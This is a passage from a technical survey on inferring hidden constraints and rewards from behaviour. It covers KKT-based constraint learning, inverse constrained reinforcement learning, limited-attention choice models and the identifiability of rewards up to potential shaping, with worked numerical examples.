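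The lower row belongs to the rival explanation, since −(*x* − 5)² − 4*x* equals −(*x* − 3)² − 16. A learner that sees the choices in the upper row can infer from the two high tolls that the target is 5. Without a limit, an agent with that target would have chosen 5 and 4 at the two low tolls, so there must be a limit at 3. The data could also have refuted the whole model, because no target with a fixed limit would fit an agent that chose 3 at a toll of 0 and 3.5 at a toll of 2.

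The learner can infer this much only because it assumed the shape of the objective. An objective that falls steeply beyond 3 would produce the upper row even if there were no limit, and only a very large subsidy or a change in the limit could distinguish the two cases.

### Fitting constraints and costs together

Chou and colleagues make this kind of inference for robots. Like Levine and Koltun, they treat a whole path as one outcome. The learner knows how the robot moves and where each task starts and ends. The obstacles are the same in every task, but the learner does not know where they are. It also may not know how the demonstrator weighs the different parts of the cost function.

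The method looks for obstacles and weights that make every demonstration satisfy the KKT conditions. In the notation for an agent that maximises, the condition on the gradient is

∇V(x\*; w) = Σ λᵢ ∇gᵢ(x\*) + Σ μⱼ ∇hⱼ(x\*; θ),

where the *gᵢ* are the known constraints, the *hⱼ* are the unknown ones, *θ* describes the obstacles and *w* holds the weights in the objective. The multipliers *λᵢ* and *μⱼ* can differ between demonstrations, but *θ* and *w* cannot.

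The unknown multipliers *μⱼ* multiply gradients that may also depend on the unknown *θ*, and products of unknowns make a problem hard to solve. Chou and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by building obstacles out of boxes, because the outward direction of a box's face is known in advance, whatever the box's size. The learner doesn't know which face a path is touching, so it represents this with variables that must be 0 or 1. The product of such a variable and an ordinary one can be rewritten exactly as a few linear inequalities. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, for which good commercial solvers exist. If the learner doesn't know how many boxes it needs, it starts with one and adds another whenever no solution exists. Unknown weights can be included in the same programme as long as the cost is linear in them.

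Many obstacles usually fit the demonstrations, so the learner needs to know what all of them have in common. To check whether a point is safe, it adds the requirement that some obstacle cover that point and solves the programme again. If there is no longer a solution, the point is safe under every compatible constraint. To check whether the point is certainly unsafe, it instead requires that no obstacle cover it, and again looks for the absence of a solution. If both versions have solutions, the demonstrations don't determine whether the point is safe.

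Chou and colleagues prove that points certified in this way really are safe or unsafe. The true obstacles satisfy the KKT conditions, so they are among the solutions, and whatever holds for all solutions holds for them. The proof requires that the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal and that the true constraint has the assumed form. For imperfect demonstrations, the method minimises the KKT residuals instead, and the guarantee no longer holds.

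Local optimality reveals less about obstacles than global optimality does. In one example, the demonstrated paths bend around a box. A flat barrier with no thickness, touching each path at its middle point, would block every small improvement just as well as the box. The learner therefore cannot certify any area as safe or unsafe. If it knew that the paths were the shortest possible, it could conclude that any shorter path cutting the corner must pass through something forbidden. But this inference can be wrong if the demonstrator missed a shortcut.

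The disadvantage disappears if the demonstrated paths touch an obstacle on opposite sides and the learner knows that the obstacle is a single box. The box then has to reach both sides, so the learner recovers all of it. Without the assumption about shape, the learner could not rule out two thin barriers, which would explain the same paths.

Uncertainty about the cost can prevent a learner from recovering any part of a constraint. Chou and colleagues tried two sets of possible costs on that arrangement. The first had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path longer. A demonstrator with that aim could take the same bent paths in an empty room, so the learner could certify nothing. The second had twenty unknown weights, all positive, so every candidate penalized longer movements, and the learner recovered the whole box.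 Recovery depends on whether some candidate objective would make the agent stop where it did without the constraint, and the number of unknown weights is a poor guide to that.

They also tested the method on two harder problems. In the first, a robot arm with seven joints serves drinks. It must keep the glass upright, avoid the bar and cabinet, and make no sweeping movements near the customer. People gave five demonstrations in virtual reality. The learner found the 15 unknown parameters in 17.2 seconds and recovered the complete safe and unsafe sets, although the demonstrations were imperfect. An earlier method, which samples lower-cost paths and treats them as unsafe, failed to identify the bar top and cabinet as obstacles.

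In the second problem, a drone carried a delicate load between buildings. There were 23 unknown parameters and six computer-generated demonstrations, and the learner was given only a range for each cost weight, from 0.01 to 3. It found no solution with one building, which showed that there had to be a second. Fitting all the constraints took 19.4 seconds. The earlier method located the buildings less accurately, even though it was given the exact cost.

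These results depend on demonstrations that reach the constraints. If no demonstration reaches a constraint, such as a wall, its multiplier is zero in every demonstration, so the constraint drops out of the gradient condition.

### Linear problems with an unknown feasible region

Operations researchers have studied the same question for linear problems, where the feasible region has flat sides. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, assume that the learner knows the objective and several feasible outcomes. They look for constraints that allow all of these outcomes and make the best one optimal.

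One motivating case is radiotherapy. Hospitals have guidelines for how much radiation a tumour and the organs around it should receive, but oncologists sometimes approve plans that break the guidelines and reject plans that meet them. The limits oncologists actually apply are therefore unknown, but the approved plans are examples of what those limits allow. Another is planning a diet that minimises calories or salt and that a particular person is willing to eat.

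Many feasible regions can fit the same choices. Suppose a dieter wants to minimise *x*₁ + *x*₂, the salt from two foods, and has eaten the combinations (2,1), (1,3) and (3,2). Because the region has flat sides, it must contain the triangle between these combinations. Because (2,1) is optimal, with a total of 3, the region cannot contain any combination with a lower total. The region could be the triangle alone, every combination with a total of at least 3, or any flat-sided region between the two.

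With a single observation, the smallest candidate region is that one point, and Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh note that their single-observation model can return it. More observations enlarge the smallest candidate. The learner then uses a loss function to choose among the remaining candidates, for example by favoring regions close to a prior guess. The choice reflects the learner's preferences, because the data do not support it over the alternatives.

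Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh give two reasons for taking the objective as known. If the learner had to find it as well, any objective that fit mathematically would be acceptable, and the answer would have little practical use. The learner also couldn't tell which observed outcome was best.

### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers call their version of the problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The agent acts over time to collect reward while respecting constraints that the learner has to infer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so to simplify the problem, algorithms in this field generally assume that the learner can observe the reward.

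In the basic procedure, the learner computes the best plan under the constraints it has found so far and compares it with the expert's behaviour. If the plan goes somewhere the expert never goes, the learner concludes that the place is forbidden and plans again. It stops when its plan matches the expert's behaviour.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives this idea a statistical form. The method uses the same maximum entropy model as Levine and Koltun and chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose there are three paths, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the expert always takes the one worth 1. With no constraints, the model gives that path a probability of 0.24. Forbidding the path worth 2 raises the probability to 0.73.

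In the same example, forbidding the path worth 0 as well would raise the probability to 1, although the expert had an obvious reason not to take it. Banning anything the expert didn't do makes the demonstrations more likely, so a learner that only maximises likelihood will forbid all of it. The learner needs a limit, such as a penalty on the number of constraints.

A further practical problem is that the learner needs examples of bad behaviour, which are dangerous to collect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the examples by simulation instead. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, also removes the need to know the laws of motion. It works as follows:

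1. Train a neural network on the safe demonstrations to predict how the robot moves.
2. Start from a point on a demonstration, change the actions at random, and simulate the next 24 steps.
3. Keep the simulated paths that would earn more than the demonstrated one, counting an estimate of what comes afterwards.
4. Train a second network to mark these paths as forbidden, while keeping the demonstrations allowed and close to satisfying the KKT conditions.

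The argument for step 4 is that the expert would have taken a better path if one had been allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that every better path must break a constraint if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. Global optimality is a stronger assumption than the KKT conditions need. An expert that was only locally optimal may have missed a better path that was allowed, and the method would wrongly forbid that path.

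The assumption did little harm in the tests. The table shows results for five simulated robots, each with a hidden limit. The middle column gives the share of selected paths that actually broke the limit somewhere. The last two columns count the time steps, out of 1,000, in which a robot trained with the learned constraint broke the limit. The comparison method, ICSDICE, learned its constraints from an additional set of possibly unsafe behaviour.

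| Robot and limit | Selected paths that broke the limit | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 100% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, speed of the joints | 100% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, angle of the foot | 92% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 95% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 100% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The improvement is large for the ants and the hopper and moderate for the other two. The walker still spends 7% of its time over the limit, so the learned constraint is no guarantee of safety. On four two-dimensional mazes, the predicted and the true forbidden areas overlapped by 71% on average, against 43% for ICSDICE. (The measure divides the area that both have in common by the area that either covers.)

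The method uses the reward's slopes, so it can go wrong with an approximate reward even when the approximation predicts the reward's value well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained only on values, the half-cheetah's violations rose to 133.5. They fell to 51.1 with a network trained to match the slopes as well. However, that network learned the slopes from the true reward, so the true reward still had to be known.

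### Folding a constraint into the reward

Instead of modeling constraints, the learner could take the simpler approach of adding a correction to the known reward that makes the forbidden places unattractive, as the term −4*x* did for the agent that stopped at 3. In earlier experiments, this shortcut did not reduce performance. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches theoretically and finds that each has an advantage.

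Learning corrections takes fewer samples than learning explicit constraints in the bounds that Yue and colleagues compare. The bound for constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*)², where *γ* is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. If *γ* is 0.9, the factor is 100. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's, because those must have been forbidden. Both bounds are upper limits, so the real difference may be smaller.

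Explicit constraints carry over to new situations better than corrections to the reward do. In an example from Yue and colleagues, with numbers added, one path earns a reward of 2 but goes through an unsafe place, so the expert takes a safe path that earns 1. A correction of −1.5 at the unsafe place lowers that path's reward to 0.5, which explains the choice. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. With the same correction, the unsafe path still earns 1, so the agent takes it. A rule forbidding the unsafe place would have kept the agent off that path whatever the rewards were.

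They confirmed this in four small grid worlds. The agent first learned in versions where the reward at the goal was 1, then moved to versions where that reward was between 2 and 15 and the agent's moves were less reliable. Corrections converged faster in the original worlds but led to unsafe behaviour in all the new ones. With explicit constraints, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's.

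The advantage is smaller when a constraint limits a total rather than banning something outright. Suppose a courier may use the bus lane on at most half of her trips. On one route the lane saves a minute, and she uses it on exactly half of her trips. A correction can explain this only if it penalizes each use by exactly one minute, since with any other penalty she would always or never take the lane. But at that penalty all mixtures are equally good, including taking the lane every time. On another route the lane saves two minutes and she again uses it half the time, so the penalty there would have to be two minutes.

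*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves both points in general. For some problems with limits on totals, every reward that explains the expert's behaviour also makes some unsafe behaviour optimal. And there may be no single penalty that explains the expert's behaviour in two tasks with the same constraints, even when the learner knows both rewards. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which looks only for a reward, therefore cannot reliably recover such limits.

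### One constraint, many tasks

A constraint that applies to several tasks is easier to find, because each task pushes the agent towards a different part of it. Lindner and colleagues use this to learn constraints without knowing any of the rewards. They describe each demonstrated behaviour by its expected totals of certain features, such as time spent speeding or number of crashes. If each constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals, any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. For instance, if it is safe to use the bus lane on 20% of trips and on 40%, it is also safe on 30%.

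Mixing two behaviours means choosing between them at random, not averaging their positions. A drone that can safely pass a building on the left or on the right can also safely choose a side at random, but the path halfway between the two would hit the building.

Their algorithm, CoCoRL, treats every behaviour whose totals lie within the range of such mixtures as allowed. This set corresponds to the smallest region in the diet example. The demonstrations must be safe but don't have to be optimal. No larger set is certain to be safe, because for any behaviour outside the set, some constraints that fit all the demonstrations would forbid it. If the demonstrators are optimal for varied rewards and future tasks resemble theirs, the loss from this caution disappears as demonstrations accumulate.

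In tests, CoCoRL's policies were safe in grid worlds and in a driving simulator. Methods that inferred a reward usually avoided crashes in the simulator, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, it sometimes failed to find a permitted way of driving, and the car defaulted to standing still before the junction.

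Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that a learner restricted to mixtures of what it has seen may do very badly at a new task. The driving test partly answers this objection. A learner that had seen only left and right turns could still go straight safely and earn a high reward, because the features it needed were within the range of the demonstrations. The objection still holds for tasks that require features outside that range.

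Kim and colleagues assume instead that the learner knows the reward for each task. Their algorithm finds the best behaviour for every task under the current constraint, then chooses a new constraint that penalises those behaviours as much as possible relative to the experts' behaviour, and repeats. It weights the constraint differently in each task, so Lindner and colleagues' result about shared penalties doesn't apply. In the courier example, the weights would be one minute and two minutes.

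One test of the algorithm used a maze with ten tasks, each with its own goal. From a single task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then averaging the results did not help. When the learner used all ten tasks in one calculation, it approximately recovered the maze.

Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more. Kim and colleagues show that a limit on a total can be identified up to scale if the learner sees as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, the constraint binds for every expert, and no expert's behaviour is a mixture of the others'. A grid of 100 cells with four possible moves in each would need 400 experts. They conclude that exact recovery is the wrong aim for realistic problems. If new tasks come from the same source as the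 old ones, far fewer experts are enough to learn behaviour that is, on average, nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts'. But good average behaviour doesn't rule out a serious failure on an unusual task, where a safety constraint is most useful.

### Options the agent never noticed

Economists have mostly studied a different hidden limit, which is that a shopper considers only some of the items on the shelves, even if an observer can see them all. Masatlioglu and colleagues make the mild assumption that removing an unnoticed item does not change what the shopper notices. This is enough to infer some preferences without observing which items the shopper notices.

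Suppose she picks *x* from a menu, but picks something else after the shop removes *y*. She must have noticed *y*, because otherwise she would have considered the same items as before and picked *x* again. Since she noticed *y* and chose *x* instead, she prefers *x* to *y*.

For example, a diner chooses as follows:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Soup, pie, curry | Soup |
| Soup, pie | Soup |
| Pie, curry | Pie |
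| Soup, curry | Curry |

If the diner considers every dish, no objective fits, because the choices from pairs form a cycle. Limited attention can explain them. Removing the pie from the full menu changes the choice from soup to curry, so the diner noticed the pie and prefers soup to it. Removing the curry doesn't change the choice, and the learner can't tell where the curry ranks. It may be the diner's favourite, overlooked both on the full menu and when paired with the pie. Or it may be the diner's least favourite, chosen over the soup only because the diner overlooked the soup.

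Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these comparisons, and the chains built from them, are all that can be inferred from the choices under their assumption. This leaves out many of the comparisons that ordinary revealed preference would make, including two of the three in the example.

Stronger assumptions about attention allow stronger conclusions. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti (2014) assume that the shopper notices each item with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and takes the best item she notices. If she notices none of them, she leaves without buying. The probability that she chooses an item is therefore the probability that she notices it and doesn't notice any better item.

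Suppose that when a shop offers *a* and *b*, a shopper takes *a* 50% of the time, *b* 30% of the time, and neither 20% of the time. Two explanations fit:

| | *a* is better | *b* is better |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of noticing *a* | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Probability of noticing *b* | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Takes *a* from the pair | 50% | 50% |
| Takes *b* from the pair | 30% | 30% |
| Takes neither | 20% | 20% |
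| Takes *b* when it is alone | 60% | 30% |

If *a* is better, the shopper takes *b* only when she notices it and misses *a*, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If *b* is better, she takes it whenever she notices it. No amount of data from offering the pair can separate these explanations, but the shop can separate them by offering *b* alone. Sales of *b* will then double if *a* is better and stay the same if *b* is better.

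The same test works for longer menus. Removing an item raises the sales of everything worse than it and leaves the sales of everything better unchanged, so the learner can find the whole ranking by removing items one at a time. This assumes that removing an item doesn't change how often shoppers notice the others. If *b* is better than *a* but shoppers notice it twice as often when it is the only item on the menu, its sales will double, and the learner will wrongly conclude that *a* is better.

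Levon Barseghyan, Maura Coughlin, Francesca Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, avoid assumptions about how attention works. Their main model specifies only a minimum number of options that each person considers, and it lets the options people consider depend on their preferences in any way.

"Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences" studies how American households chose the deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, for car collision insurance. The available deductibles were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. If a household considered at least three of the five, it passed up at least two that it liked no better than the one it chose, so its choice cannot be one of its two least favorite. Each choice therefore rules out the levels of risk aversion at which the chosen deductible would rank fourth or fifth. Many levels usually remain,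 so the method gives a range instead of a single estimate.

Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim pays an extra $40 a year for a $500 deductible instead of a $1,000 one, which saves it only $25 a year on average. A learner who assumes that the household compared all five deductibles on offer will conclude that it is averse to risk. But the household may hardly mind risk and may never have considered the $1,000 deductible.

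Barseghyan and colleagues found that low risk aversion could explain the data, as long as households differed in which deductibles they considered. The purchases of more than three in four households could be explained only by a limited choice set. An insurer that ignored this possibility could mistake customers' failure to consider some deductibles for high risk aversion.

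## Choices that unfold over time: inverse reinforcement learning

Unlike a household that makes a single choice of insurance deductible, many agents make a series of choices, each of which affects the options they have next. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward behind such a series.

### Reward and state value

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state *s′*. The agent also receives a reward *r*(*s*,*a*), and a discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's objective is the expected value of

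r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

A policy *π* gives the probability *π*(*a*|*s*) of each action in each state. The learner usually knows the transitions and the discount factor and observes enough behaviour to work out the policy.

The state value *v*(*s*) is the total discounted reward expected from state *s* onwards, whereas the reward covers a single step. A visit to the dentist has a low reward but leads to a state with a high value. Someone who sees only that a patient keeps going to the dentist can't tell whether the patient cares about healthy teeth or enjoys the visits themselves.

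### Why relabelling the reward can change behaviour

Applying an increasing transformation to the whole objective doesn't change the agent's choices, but applying one to the reward at each step can reverse them, because the agent adds up the rewards. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, 1 and 1, another gives 0, 0 and 2, and there is no discounting. The totals are 3 and 2, so the agent takes the first path. If we square every reward, the totals become 3 and 4, and the agent takes the second.

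Squaring the totals instead gives 9 and 4, which keeps their order. The best plan therefore stays the same as long as the agent knows which path each plan leads to. When outcomes are uncertain, squaring the totals can also change which plan is best. A certain total of 3 is better than an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5, but after squaring, the certain total is worth 9 and the gamble averages 12.5.

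Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't either, as long as the agent can't change how long the task lasts.

### The rewards that fit one policy

Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises its total reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. This "entropy regularisation" produces a softmax policy, in which every action has some chance and better actions have a higher one. If the weight on the bonus is 1, the policy is

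π(a|s) = exp( r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s) ),

where E[*v*(*s′*)] is the average value of the next state, and state values include the bonus. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The learner knows everything on the right except *v*, and Cao and colleagues prove that every function *v* gives a reward consistent with *π*. To see why, choose any *v* and compute *r* from the formula. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, counting both the reward and what follows, is then log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*). Under the softmax rule, the state value is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these action values, which equals *v*(*s*) because the probabilities add up to 1. Since *γ* is less than 1, no other state values are consistent with that reward.

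Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* degrees of freedom in the rewards, one for each state.

In a made-up example, a commuter is either at home or at the office, and at each step stays or moves to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows three rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour, all with *v*(home) = 0.

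| State and action | Observed probability | Reward if *v*(office) = 0 | Reward if *v*(office) = 10 | Reward if *v*(office) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Home, go to the office | 0.5 | −0.69 | −9.69 | 8.31 |
| Office, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 | −1.22 |
| Office, go home | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 | −11.61 |

If being at the office is worth 10 to a commuter, they must hate the journey there, or they would go more often. The learner cannot distinguish this commuter from one who loves the journey but for whom being at the office is worth −10, however long it watches.

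The rewards in the table differ by potential shaping. The reward for *v*(office) = 10 subtracts 9 from the first reward when the commuter goes to the office and adds 10 when they go home. The 10 is worth 9 after one step of discounting, so a round trip changes nothing. If the commuter stays longer at the office, the extra 1 they earn at each step there offsets the further discounting of the 10. In general, the added terms along any path cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Andrew Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

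### When the environment changes

Suppose roadworks make half of the trips to the office fail, leaving the commuter at home. If the rewards for setting out stay as in the table, the three columns predict that the commuter will set out 50%, 7% and 94% of the time. The figure is 7% with *v*(office) = 10 because the commuter hates the journey and often doesn't reach the office. With *v*(office) = −10, it is 94% because they enjoy the journey and often avoid the office.

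The predictions would agree at 50% if the shaping terms depended on actually arriving. Before the roadworks, setting out always meant arriving, so the learner had no data on the value of setting out and failing to arrive. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. They define "*S′*-redistribution" as any change to the reward that keeps its average over the next states the same. Such a change can give an impossible step any reward. They prove that if the data don't rule out these changes, the expected reward of every action whose transitions have changed is completely undetermined in the new environment.

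*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that after any change in the transitions, however small, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, if the agent's actions affect where it goes. With a new discount factor, the shaping terms no longer cancel exactly. They leave a remainder equal to the change in *γ* times E[*v*(*s′*)], which can outweigh the true reward because *v* can be as large as we like.

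These theorems rule out a guarantee, but a learner with sensible assumptions about the reward may still predict well. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities. The ambiguity does no harm if the environment stays the same, because Skalse and Abate prove that all the rewards compatible with a softmax policy then rank every possible policy in the same order.

### What strictly optimal behaviour leaves open

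A softmax agent's choices reveal more about its reward than a strictly optimal agent's do. The commuter stays at the office four times as often as they leave, so staying must be better by log 4, or 1.39, when later rewards are included. Now suppose a strictly optimal commuter always goes to the office and always stays there. The learner can still choose any *v*. The chosen actions must then have the reward *v*(*s*) − *γ*E[*v*(*s′*)], but the others can have any reward that makes them worse than the chosen ones. If *v* is 0 everywhere, the reward for staying at home could be −0.01 or −1,000,000.

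Skalse and colleagues prove that this describes the whole compatible set when the learner sees every optimal action in every state. That is enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment, but Skalse and Abate show that it does not determine how the other policies rank, except in special cases such as a single state with two actions. The ranking matters because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the global optimum, and a policy that is mediocre under one compatible reward could be terrible under the true one.

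The learner recovers even less if the agent always breaks ties the same way, since an action it never takes may be just as good as the one it takes. If the learner sees only the agent's paths, it also learns little about places the agent never visits. For example, the office gym could be wonderful, but the commuter never goes because getting there is too unpleasant.

### How the ambiguity depends on the data

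Skalse and colleagues work out what various kinds of data leave undetermined, even when the data are unlimited. Some of the data are comparisons, in which a person judges which of two paths is better. In the noisy versions, the person makes more mistakes when the two paths' totals are close, according to a softmax rule. "Shaping with equal starts" means potential shaping in which *v* has the same value at every possible starting state.

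| What the learner observes | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The exact worth of each action, including what follows | *S′*-redistribution |
| A softmax policy | *S′*-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Paths sampled from a softmax policy | The same, plus the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Paths of an agent that takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the visited states |
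| The total reward of every complete path | Shaping with *v* = 0 at the starts, and unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with equal starts, and unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of paths | Impossible steps and positive scaling; in some environments, every increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero |
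| Error-free comparisons of complete paths | At least shaping with equal starts, positive scaling and unreachable steps |
| Choices between gambles over complete paths | Exactly shaping with equal starts, positive scaling and unreachable steps |

Error-free comparisons of parts of paths are the only data that can fail to rule out general increasing transformations of the reward. If every task ends after one step, for example, the person never compares sums. The comparisons then show only how single rewards rank and, when a step is compared with doing nothing, whether its reward is positive. Any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero therefore fits them equally well. In a longer task, a comparison such as 1, 1, 1 against 0, 0, 2 rules out squaring, because the first sum is larger before squaring and smaller after.

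Noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward function than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two total rewards are. This inference depends heavily on the assumed form of the mistakes.

When transitions are random, error-free comparisons between guaranteed paths may also not be enough to find an optimal policy. An agent may have to choose between a guaranteed total of 3 and a gamble that yields 0 or 5, and the ranking of those three totals doesn't determine which option is better.

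### Known constraints that bind

The normal-cone rule explains where the free function *v* comes from and why binding constraints add to the ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes behaviour by the share of time the agent spends on each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these shares, so a problem that unfolds over time becomes a single choice from a feasible set with flat sides.

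The shares have to balance, since an agent can spend time in a state only if it starts there or arrives from somewhere. This gives one equation per state, and the state values act as the multipliers on these equations. A multiplier on an equation can be positive or negative, which is why *v* can be any function. A safety limit, such as a maximum rate of crashes, is an inequality, so its multiplier cannot be negative. For a softmax agent, the compatible rewards are therefore

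r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + Σ ξᵢcᵢ(s,a), with every ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where *cᵢ* is the quantity that the *i*-th binding limit restricts and *ξᵢ* is its multiplier.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. An unconstrained softmax agent would take the second action 88% of the time, but a rule allows it at most 75%, so the agent takes it exactly 75% of the time. A learner who ignores the rule would infer from the three-to-one odds that the second action's reward is higher by log 3, about 1.10, while one who accounts for the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.10. The true difference is 2, and the multiplier on the rule accounts for the other 0.90.

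If someone lifts the rule, the learner who ignored it will predict that the agent keeps the share at 75%, while the learner who accounted for it can predict only that the share will be at least 75%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that recovery up to potential shaping depends on the entropy bonus, even without safety limits. Suppose we replace the bonus with a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared action probabilities. With rewards of 0 and 2, the agent always takes the second action, as it would for any difference of 1 or more, because the first action's probability can't fall below zero. An entropy bonus prevents this by keeping every probability above zero. Precise conclusions about rewards therefore depend on an assumption about how the agent randomises, and that assumption is hard to justify for people.

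They prove that, for entropy and similar bonuses, the compatible rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour under all nearby transitions and all levels of the limits only if they differ by at most a constant. One way to narrow the rewards this far is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Only one reward then fits, provided that no combination of the features can reproduce potential shaping or the costs *cᵢ*. A learner who knows the transitions can check this condition, but not whether the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

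### The same problem in econometrics

Economists have studied nearly the same model since the 1980s, calling it "dynamic discrete choice". At every step each action comes with a random bonus or penalty, or "shock", that the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent takes the best action after counting these shocks, rather than randomising. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choices have softmax probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models then produce the same policy and the same distribution of paths. A record of states and actions therefore can't show whether an agent is deliberately randomising or always choosing the best action for reasons the observer can't see.

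Kang credits the potential-shaping ambiguity to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who established it in 2002, nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues proved the version for entropy regularisation. Economists usually resolve the ambiguity with an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward the learner takes as known. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. With one reward known per state, the learner can solve for *v* and then for all the other rewards.

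Kang stresses that an anchor does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. This is true of choices in the observed environment, but the anchor can affect predictions in other environments. If the learner sets the reward for staying put to 0 in both places, the commuter's reward is 4.23 for going to the office and −5.62 for going home. If it instead sets the reward for moving to 0, the commuter's reward is 0.43 for staying at home and 0.95 for staying at the office. When half the trips to the office fail, the learner predicts that the commuter will set out 78% of the time under the first anchor and 47% under the second. An anchor is safe for such predictions only if there is good reason to believe the reward assigned to it.

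Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method from 2017, is meant to separate shaping from the rest of the apparent reward. A classifier is trained to tell the expert's steps from an agent's, while the agent is trained to fool it. Kang shows that even when this training succeeds perfectly, it recovers only log *π*. Separating out the reward requires further conditions, including fixed transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. No such reward fits the commuter, because their even split at home would require both places to have the same state value, while their behaviour at the office would require different ones.

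For some purposes, such as comparing two policies, the learner doesn't need the true reward. Every compatible reward gives the same difference in value between the policies, as long as the transitions stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses log *π* as a stand-in for the true reward. Starting from home, the commuter would get a total of −6.93 by staying home forever and −2.70 by going to the office and staying there. All three columns of the table give these totals. The paper also provides confidence intervals for such comparisons without assuming a particular formula for the reward.

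The scale of the reward remains arbitrary because doubling both the reward and the weight on the entropy bonus would leave the agent's choices unchanged. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set that weight to 1. They also treat the discount factor as known, because recovering it requires further assumptions or data.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect two ways of fitting a reward. The first is to choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely, and the second is to choose the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. The two give the same answer with unlimited data but can differ when data is limited and transitions are random. The second is easier to compute because it remains a convex problem. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the squared error in the weights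 shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. This error excludes any change in the weights that does not affect behaviour. More demonstrations will give better estimates of the commuter's probabilities, but they will not determine the value of being at the office.

### Inferring a reward from a single state

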